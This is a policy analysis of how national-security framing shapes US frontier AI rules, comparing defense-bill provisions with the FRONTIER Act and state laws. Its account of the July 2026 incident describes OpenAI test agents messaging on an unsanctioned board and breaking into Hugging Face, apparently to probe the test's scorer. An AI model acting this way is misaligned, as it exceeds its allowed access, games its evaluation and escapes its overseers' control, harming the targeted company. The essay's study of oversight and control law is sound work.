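# How national-security framing narrows the content of frontier AI rules

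## The claim and the background it needs

National-security framing means justifying a rule by pointing to foreign adversaries, cyberattacks and weapons. In United States policy on artificial intelligence, it has had more legislative success than other framings. Kraus (2026) found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had occurred within the annual defense bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill addressed to AI developers in general, was still under revision at the start of December 2026.

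That record raises the suspicion that rules enacted as security measures may be narrower than rules written to protect the public. This claim has three parts.

1. Selection: security-framed rules concentrate on the theft of AI models, on Chinese access to models and chips, and on models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.
2. Omission: they leave out the danger that a model itself behaves in ways nobody intended, and they leave out harms to society such as discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and job loss.
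3. Information: they move what developers and agencies learn about these models into classified channels, where the public and most outside researchers cannot check it.

Each part of the claim could be true without the others. Congress could write a bill mostly about theft and still add a clause on misbehaving models, or it could write a narrow bill that makes every report public. International-relations scholars call the general mechanism securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures and less debate. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Zhang, 2026) uses the concept to compare AI governance in the United States, the European Union and China.

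### The hazards, with an example of each

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the frontier moves, policymakers have to decide which models count, and they use different measures. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Executive Order 14409, a presidential order of June 2026 on early government access to new models, uses hacking ability instead and has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which models qualify (Federal Register, 2026). A very large model with mediocre hacking skills would fall under only the FRONTIER Act, while a small model built for hacking could fall under only the order. Policymakers who choose a measure are therefore already choosing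 which hazard to regulate, before they write any duties.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. If an intruder copied them from an American company's servers for a foreign competitor, the competitor would get the trained model without paying to train it. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, a statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) lists weights among the things China may want to steal, along with training algorithms, tacit know-how and chips. He says the purposes of such theft would be to help China's own industry and to undercut American markets and influence.

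Chinese developers could gain access to restricted chips without theft by renting computing power on them in data centers outside China. The Commerce Department addressed this gap with an interim rule in November 2026, as Lau and colleagues recounted.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026, illustrates the cyber hazard. It can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which cuts the time an attacker needs, and Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The weapons hazard is similar, in that a model could supply the missing laboratory steps to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen.

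In all of these cases a person with bad intentions uses the model or steals it. A misaligned model, by contrast, pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. Loss of control means that a model acts outside the ability of its developer or user to direct or stop it. One event in July 2026 shows both. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's interpretation, they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This was misalignment because nobody had asked them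 to do that. It was also a temporary loss of control, because the attack ran from July 11 to 13 and OpenAI, according to its own incident report, did not discover its agents' likely role until July 20.

The same event was also a cyberattack. A drafter who thinks only in terms of break-ins could write a rule about it, such as one requiring stronger defenses at the target or faster reporting of intrusions, without asking why the agents did it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam instead wanted to add provisions on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside the computing environment its developer set for it.

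Societal harms can occur without an adversary, a weapon, or a misbehaving model. For example, an employer may screen applicants with a model trained on past hiring decisions, and the model may rank people from certain neighborhoods lower. Those applicants are worse off even though the model works as designed and no foreign government has tampered with it.

### Statutes, executive orders and the defense bill

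A bill becomes a statute when both chambers of Congress pass it in identical form and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The president can issue an executive order alone. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders* that the Constitution does not address such orders and that no statute grants a general power to issue them; their legal effect depends on the authority behind each one. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it. For example, George W. Bush revoked an order of Bill Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*).

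The practical difference for AI developers is large, because Congress can impose a duty on a private company and penalize violations, while a president can mostly only direct agencies unless an existing statute gives him more power. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported. The same limit comes up in the dispute over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The main attempts to override state AI laws in the year to November 2026 came through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these was a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that the administration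 has no power to preempt state law by such means.

Statutes are more valuable but harder to pass. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy, is the major exception to that difficulty. The Senate Armed Services Committee counted the fiscal year 2026 act as the 65th annual NDAA.

This regularity is a little odd, because the NDAA provides no money. Congress uses it to establish programs, set policy and guide how the Pentagon spends funds that other bills supply, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) explains in its *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the bill. Congress treats the NDAA as "must-pass", though nothing in the Constitution requires it to. One reason is that many of the powers in each year's act expire when the fiscal year ends on September 30. That deadline cannot be the whole explanation, since Congress usually misses it. Since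 fiscal 1977 the act has come an average of 45 days into the new fiscal year, and the 2026 act took 78, according to the CRS report *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). The CRS *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process credits six decades of enactment to consistent procedures and schedules, with the House and Senate armed services committees going through hearings, amendment sessions (called markups) and floor debate in much the same order each year.

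Because the annual defense authorization act always passes, legislators attach other measures to it. The fiscal 2026 act included a Coast Guard authorization, a fentanyl bill and a bill on abducted Ukrainian children, according to the short titles listed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. A House member who wants to add a provision under another committee's jurisdiction typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to consider it separately. Senate committee chairs can also hold up additions. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in December 2026 three bills restricting China's access to AI chips and chipmaking tools needed approval from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, before they could be added to the fiscal 2027 act.

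Once a provision is in the defense bill, it is hard to vote against. For fiscal 2026, the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text between themselves and released it on December 8, 2025. The House passed it two days later, and the Senate accepted it without changes. A member who disliked one AI section could oppose it only by voting against the whole 1,259-page bill. But the same few negotiators can also remove provisions. Eastland described how Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied with White House backing to strip an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 package.

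Congress has made AI law mainly in defense bills, largely because few other bills reach the president's desk. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expected even fewer to do so in a midterm election year, and counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Many of those provisions concern the military's own use of AI, such as a pilot program for maintaining ground vehicles, and put no duty on the companies that build frontier models. The provisions show that the defense bill is a good place to legislate about AI, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it is a good place to regulate frontier developers.

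### Framing, vehicle and agency

The claim, as usually stated, conflates three things: the argument supporters make for a rule (its framing), the bill or order that contains it (its vehicle), and the body that administers it (its agency). Often all three are tied to national security. For example, Congress justified section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act by the threat of foreign theft and sabotage of AI, put it in a defense bill, and assigned the NSA to write the protective guidance.

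A security rationale and a defense bill don't always go together. In September 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* an attempt to change competition law through the defense bill. The year before, negotiators had dropped a preemption provision from the defense bill shortly before it passed. Neither subject is obviously a defense matter. Conversely, President Trump presented a permitting law in December 2026 as a way to compete with China, although it passed as a separate bill. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes a requirement in the law that protects household budgets: new data centers must plan to pay for any increase in electricity demand or build their own power supply. A civilian agency can also enforce a security measure in a defense bill. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that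 Scott cleared, has a security purpose and is part of a defense bill, yet the Commerce Department would enforce its location tracking for exported chips.

Keeping these apart matters because each suggests a different cause for the same gap. If a defense bill contains nothing on discrimination, the reason may be that its sponsors talked only about China. Another committee's chair may instead have refused the waiver letter, in which case the choice of a defense bill as the vehicle narrowed the content, and a speech about fairness would have changed nothing. Or Congress may have given the job to an intelligence agency with no mandate to study hiring software. Secrecy can also have different causes. The Senate Armed Services Committee held its full markup of the fiscal 2026 bill in closed session, as did all but one of its subcommittees, and this applied to every subject in the bill, so the secrecy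 came from the vehicle. The classified process by which the government measures hacking skill under Executive Order 14409, however, is part of the rule itself.

### What would count as evidence

A useful test of the claim is to compare security-framed rules with rules that lawmakers wrote for public safety. A defense bill with no clause on societal harms proves very little by itself, since bills leave out most things. If the public-safety rules cover misalignment, loss of control or discrimination and the security-framed rules do not, the claim gains support. If both leave out discrimination, framing is probably not the reason. A single proposal that lost its misalignment clauses as its framing shifted to security in Congress would be better evidence, because the subject and many of the people would stay the same.

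Any security-framed rule that covers the supposedly missing hazards would count against the claim, and the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act has some candidates. Section 1535 sets up a Pentagon committee to plan for artificial general intelligence, commonly understood as AI that could do most human thinking work, and to prepare policy on its risks. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to develop testing standards that include fairness and transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These sections are exceptions to a claim of total omission, but they are weaker evidence against a claim about frontier developers because the duties fall on government departments.

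The meaning of the word "security" doesn't settle whether the framing narrows the rules. A writer in War on the Rocks (2025), a national-security publication, counted control and alignment among the urgent security risks of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists misinformation among near-term security threats and disputes the idea that loosening regulation makes a country safer. Because people can count these hazards as security risks when they want to, the claim has to be about what legislators do in practice.

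Some supporters of a security focus choose that frame because they want narrow rules, and this rival explanation would fit much of the same evidence. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* recommends concentrating on national security and a few other acute problems, such as deepfake fraud, to leave the industry room to experiment. Where a sponsor starts from that view, the preference for narrow rules came before the framing. Distinguishing the two explanations requires drafting history, such as earlier versions of a bill and what its sponsors had asked for, but there is often little of that history for bills that committee leaders finish in private.

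The claim about information depends on whether a rule requires secrecy or only permits it. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act is a useful case because it covers autonomous weapons, one of the most clearly military uses of AI. When the Pentagon waives its own policy on these weapons, it must notify the congressional defense committees in an unclassified document, with a classified annex only as necessary. This requirement counts against the strong version of the claim, that security rules always require classification. But the notice goes to the committees rather than the public, so the section leaves open how much people outside Congress can see.

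## What frontier laws written for public safety cover

Judging whether security bills are narrow requires comparing them with rules written to protect the public. The obvious US examples are three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315) and a House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the draft's frontier provisions drew on the three state laws, as Hendrix reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Similarities among the four are therefore weaker evidence than similarities among independently written rules would be.

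### Who has duties

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the statutory definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal-research service. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports too, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The journalist Rebecca Kern summarizes these requirements in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI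 helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Where those laws turn out to be narrow, the companies' influence is a possible cause unrelated to security framing.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the one below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.
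- A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed outside organization to assess whether its safeguards are good enough.

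The lowest tier has no revenue test, which closes a gap in the June draft. That draft applied its binding requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could have trained a frontier model without being subject to those requirements.

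The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to get dangerous abilities out of smaller training runs, the bill would therefore not cover those models.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the FRONTIER Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

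- It gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition is nearly the same as the federal bill's, with matching thresholds and a matching clause on evading control. But its weapons clause leaves out cyber weapons and requires "expert-level assistance," while the federal bill's only test for assistance is whether it is publicly available.

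Clauses on help with weapons and on cyberattacks would fit easily in a defense bill. Evading control is different because it requires no adversary or malicious user. If security-framed rules regularly drop the clause on evading control while keeping the others, that gives real support to the claim about misalignment. But the clause is narrower than it looks, because a model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk under the public-safety bill only if mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss could foreseeably follow.

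SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude some risks, including any that arise from lawful activity of the federal government. If the Pentagon lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed 60 people, neither text would treat the danger of those deaths as a catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. These laws leave military AI to others, which in the United States largely means the committees that write the defense bill. Provisions like section 1061 on autonomous weapons address uses of AI that the public-safety rules do not cover.

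### What developers must report

The incident rules come closer to misalignment than the risk definition does. Under the FRONTIER Act any of four events is a "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

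The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

SB 53 lists the same events, but it counts unauthorized access to weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. This makes the clause on weights nearly useless against ordinary espionage, since a foreign company that copies a model to save on training costs doesn't injure anyone. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition for both events, so it covers theft more fully without leaving out loss of control. Theft is the central security worry, while loss of control is much less often treated as a security issue.

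The July break-in at Hugging Face shows what the condition does. Under SB 53's wording, OpenAI's loss of control over its agents would have been an incident only if someone had been hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act it would probably have counted, assuming that the model behind the agents exceeded the computing threshold. OpenAI might have objected that the agents were taking part in a test, and the bill doesn't define loss of control, but its exception for tests applies only to deception. OpenAI identified its agents' likely role on July 20, so its report would have been due on July 23, which happens to be the day Obernolte introduced the bill. (OpenAI had told the public two days earlier.)

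Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. By contrast, their bill would not cover the breach, even though it is about losing control of AI and the breach is the best-known example. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of covered systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

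The FRONTIER Act requires rather little after an incident. A report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model; anything more depends on later regulations. The bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power, although the official could order an extra outside assessment of a very large developer. The bill also does not specify how to keep a model contained. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes an amendment that Representative Subramanyam proposed to address this gap.

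### What the public would see

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's published framework must explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests its models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover how the company protects its weights from theft. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

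The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual audit of whether a large developer followed its own framework. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay must not depend on the result. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework. For the very large developers, the licensed organization therefore has to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months. Illinois' annual audits, like the first kind, test compliance.

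The federal bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The greater the expected benefits, the more danger an assessor could accept, and the bill does not explain how to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a city being destroyed.

Developers must publish the audits and assessments within 30 days, but they may redact them on grounds that include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A developer must describe and justify what it removes from its own reports, keep that material for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Federal and participating state officials can request a review of redactions in the six-monthly assessments, but the bill sets up no such review for the developer's own reports.

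Other material would never reach the public in full. Incident reports would be confidential, as would the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send roughly every three months. Congress and the president would get anonymized yearly incident totals, starting by January 2028. The bill would exempt the six-monthly assessments held by the Commerce Department from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. A developer that releases a model to a customer under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone the public report until a wider release, provided the Under Secretary gets it on time.

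Public-safety rules therefore allow more secrecy than their name suggests. Only secrecy beyond that level in a defense bill supports the claim that national-security framing narrows the content of frontier AI rules. A classified test result with no public version would go beyond it, but a public report with a few justified redactions would not.

### The power to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary first issues a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. A provisional order expires within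 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. Willful violators could face up to 10 years in prison.

The scope of this power depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk therefore has to be present or close, but the deaths it could cause might be years away. Read literally, the definition would allow an order against a model whose escape could foreseeably kill many people at some later date, though a court might well require something closer to an emergency.

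Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. Obernolte and Trahan's bill thus puts the decision in a civilian department. The Secretary would have to send each order to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, but not to the armed services or intelligence committees. Yet the notice must be unclassified only as far as practicable and may have a classified annex, much like the Pentagon's notice under section 1061. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but need not publish provisional ones, so a model could be off for six weeks before the public had any right to know.

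### From discussion draft to rewrite

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The June draft also covered workforce programs, cybersecurity and research, and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its sponsors split it up by committee. The House referred the safety part to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December.

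Some content changed between the draft and the July bill. The draft would have given oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, with $300 million over three years. The July bill instead creates the Under Secretary and authorizes no money beyond registration fees. It also lacks the whistleblower protections that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's requirements. But the emergency power covers a developer's internal use, and the incident rules cover loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

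After Democrats won the House in November 2026, Trahan began a rewrite. Her November 19 outline would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would expand independent verification. It would also preserve state laws stronger than the federal one, whereas the July text would have displaced parts of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people. Obernolte had not signed on, and at the end of November there was still no full text. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks but thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law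 uncertain.

The rewrite suggests that a bill framed around public safety can gain provisions on control as it develops. But it is only a proposal, so it is limited evidence, and it does not show whether such a bill can pass with those provisions.

### The harms that public-safety laws leave out

Most societal harms also fall outside these laws. Even if an employer's screening model ranked people from certain neighborhoods lower and wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants, nobody would die, no property would be damaged and there would be no single incident. Job loss and surveillance fail the catastrophic-risk test for similar reasons. Some manipulation could qualify, because theft by false pretense is on the list of autonomous crimes, but only if a model swindled people out of more than $1 billion in one incident.

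The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes a little further. It says developers of the most capable models must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, as well as risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This shows that a frontier rule can cover at least one societal harm. Discrimination in hiring, however, falls mainly under the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses.

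The FRONTIER Act similarly leaves some matters to other laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that states could still apply general laws, regulate those who deploy and use AI, and protect minors. On this view, the bill omits discrimination because civil-rights law is supposed to handle it, though one can doubt that it does so well. If drafters with a public-safety purpose also leave discrimination out, its absence from a defense bill is very weak evidence that security framing narrows the rules. Whether a defense bill covers loss of control and deception is a better test, because the FRONTIER Act does cover them.

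| Law | Risks named | Public disclosure | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Mass casualties or $1 billion in losses from weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattack or crime, or a model evading control | Safety framework from developers with revenue above $500 million | No annual audit |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic risk | Safety disclosures | No annual audit |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Catastrophic risk | Among the state rules the FRONTIER Act's July text would displace | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
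| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | As in SB 53, plus assistance with cyber weapons | Framework, report on each released model, audits and assessments, all with redactions allowed | Annual compliance audit for large developers; assessment of adequacy at least every six months for very large ones |

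## How a security bill selects what it will carry

An AI proposal can drop out of the yearly defense bill at several points. To stay in, it usually needs:

1. a link to defense;
2. an adversary or weapon that its supporters can name;
3. a duty that an existing agency can carry out, preferably a defense or intelligence agency;
4. consent from the committees with a claim on its subject;
5. support, or at least no determined opposition, in the closing talks between House and Senate leaders.

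Committee consent and the final negotiations are part of congressional procedure. The other requirements usually apply, with exceptions. Together, these requirements could produce a narrow bill even if no legislator wanted one.

### Defense link, adversary and agency

Broad proposals become narrower when they are tied to defense. In July 2025 the House and Senate armed services committees approved separate versions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Their AI provisions overlapped on planning for missile defense, data centers on military installations and cybersecurity, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2025).

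A legislator can fit a wider concern into a security bill by rewriting it as a rule for the Pentagon. Representative Valerie Foushee did this with surveillance in June 2026. Her amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have barred Pentagon funds for AI systems used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it. It would not have applied to a city police department or a data broker using the same software. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a provision to stop the use of government data to train commercial models. That provision protects the Pentagon as a customer but gives no new rights to other people whose data companies use for training.

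This requirement is looser than it sounds. *H.R. 8800* (House Rules Committee Democrats, 2026) lists the amendments that members submitted for fiscal 2027, including one on payments for federal coal leases and another to exempt veterans from work requirements for food aid. The Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the House floor, allowed more than 300 amendments and blocked hundreds. *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* (Picon, 2026) reports that the committee blocked two that would have sped up the Pentagon's own reviews of wind projects, but allowed some on geothermal energy and electric vehicles. A defense link evidently doesn't guarantee a vote, and party leaders' preferences can matter more.

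A named adversary makes a proposal easier to defend. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, presented the fiscal 2026 measures on sanctions, chips and AI as a way to position America against China, according to Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'*. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who rarely agrees with Scott, summed up the three chip bills of 2026 as keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China and tagging chips that leave the country, according to Eastland. Hiring discrimination involves no comparable adversary, and neither does a model that deceives its own developer, unless someone argues that China might exploit the deception.

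The need for an adversary matters mainly for measures that restrict private business, since those have opponents with money to spend. Provisions that only govern how the Pentagon manages its own AI don't need an adversary.

Each provision in a security bill needs an agency to carry it out, which favors tasks that a defense or intelligence body can add to its existing work. The fiscal 2025 defense authorization act established an AI Security Center within the NSA. But according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024), it left out a bill to authorize the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives civilian researchers access to computing power. That omission may have had other causes, including cost.

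The chip bills show that the agency need not be military. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, directs a Commerce Department official to require export licenses for certain chips. Commerce already licenses exports, so the bill gives an existing office a stricter instruction. The FRONTIER Act would need a new under secretary and a system for licensing outside assessors. Drafters could put both in a defense bill, but they would be asking the armed services committees to carry a new civilian regulator.

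### Committee consent

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which had primary jurisdiction over the three chip bills, supported them early. It approved the AI Overwatch Act 42–2 in January 2026, the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March and the Match Act 36–8 in April, according to the conservative policy group American Compass. Scott's approval mattered because the AI Overwatch Act had gone to the Banking Committee in the Senate. A chair in that position can also get his own priorities into the bill. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) lists his bill on land purchases near military bases among the items in the final fiscal 2026 text.

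A broad proposal usually needs the consent of more committee chairs. Obernolte and Trahan's original discussion draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. If each chair had an 80% chance of agreeing to let a proposal into a larger bill, and the chairs decided independently, a proposal that needed two chairs' consent would have a 64% chance of getting it, and one that needed eight would have about a 17% chance. Real chairs don't decide independently, and a popular measure may persuade all of them at once. Still, the need for consent can favor narrow proposals even when no chair objects to breadth as such.

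Committees also resist changes that would make broad AI bills easier to handle. In November 2026, some incoming Democratic committee leaders tried to protect their jurisdictions by lobbying against a select House panel on AI, according to a Semafor report relayed by Lau and colleagues.

A provision that crosses committee jurisdictions is at a disadvantage because it needs the consent of more committees. A rule on AI in hiring concerns labor and civil rights, and perhaps consumer protection. A rule on loss of control could fit within one committee if it dealt only with developers' safeguards. The need for consent therefore better explains why a bill omits societal harms than why it omits rules on misalignment.

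### What the fiscal 2026 act carried

The Congressional Research Service summary of the fiscal 2026 defense act describes 14 sections that mention AI or come under its AI heading. The table puts each section in one row, by the hazard the summary names or plainly implies. Sections without such a hazard go in the last row.

| Hazard | Sections | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of AI systems, tampering with them or attacks on them | 1512, 1513, 1515, 6601 | 4 |
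| AI supplied by adversary countries | 1532, 6604 | 2 |
| A model's own performance or conduct, including unfairness | 1533, 6603 | 2 |
| None: adoption, resources or general planning | 1531, 1534, 1535, 1542, 5301, 6602 | 6 |

Six of the eight sections that address a hazard deal with hostile outsiders or their products. Section 1512, for example, requires a Pentagon policy on dangers such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from intelligence agencies' systems.

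Section 1533 is an exception because it sets up a Pentagon team to write standards for models' performance and for compliance with the department's ethical principles. This section and the intelligence agencies' testing standards in section 6603 show that drafters can include standards for a model's conduct in a defense bill when the government is the user.

None of the 14 sections addresses the danger that a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, which goes against part of the usual claim about security-framed rules. The act also focuses less on threats than that claim suggests, because six sections are about using AI, paying for it or planning for it. For instance, Section 1534 creates a task force to build isolated computing environments for the Pentagon's experiments and training, not for containing a dangerous model.

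The count depends somewhat on how the provisions are sorted. Section 1535, on the committee that plans for artificial general intelligence, is in the last row because the summary mentions no risk. The statute itself calls for policy on risks, and moving the section would raise the row on models' conduct from two to three. The summary also covers only 14 of the nearly two dozen AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues counted, and omits section 1061 on autonomous weapons.

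The duties all fall on government bodies. Section 1513 could reach AI companies through security requirements in Pentagon contracts, but it would impose no requirements on a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon.

### Survival as a frame

Securitization theory may explain the emphasis on outsiders. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Guo and Zhang summarize it in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, security is a status that people create by presenting an issue as a threat to survival, not an objective condition. Such an attempt is called a securitizing move, and it fails if the relevant audience doesn't accept it.

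Applying the theory also means identifying whose survival is supposedly at stake. If senators say that chip sales endanger the country's lead over China, the lead is what needs protecting. A model that wrongly rejects a job applicant harms her but doesn't affect that lead. A drafter who accepts the senators' description will therefore leave this kind of harm out of the bill without having decided that discrimination is unimportant.

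The defense bill only partly fits the theory. The theory predicts exceptional measures that escape ordinary procedure, but the defense bill is an annual law that goes through votes in committees whose chairs guard their jurisdiction. The closing talks fit better, since a few leaders settle the text in private and other members get little chance to change it.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri argues that when politicians treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, they turn policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". Leniency toward companies then looks like the only patriotic answer. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a temporary lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the added speed helps security more than the lost safeguards would have.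 He disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, for example, he says that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

Much of Abiri's evidence is statements by people with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI told the government that state AI rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption in similar terms. These statements show that people used the argument, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what legislators did. However, Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who wants safety rules, also described competition with China as the argument he hears against them.

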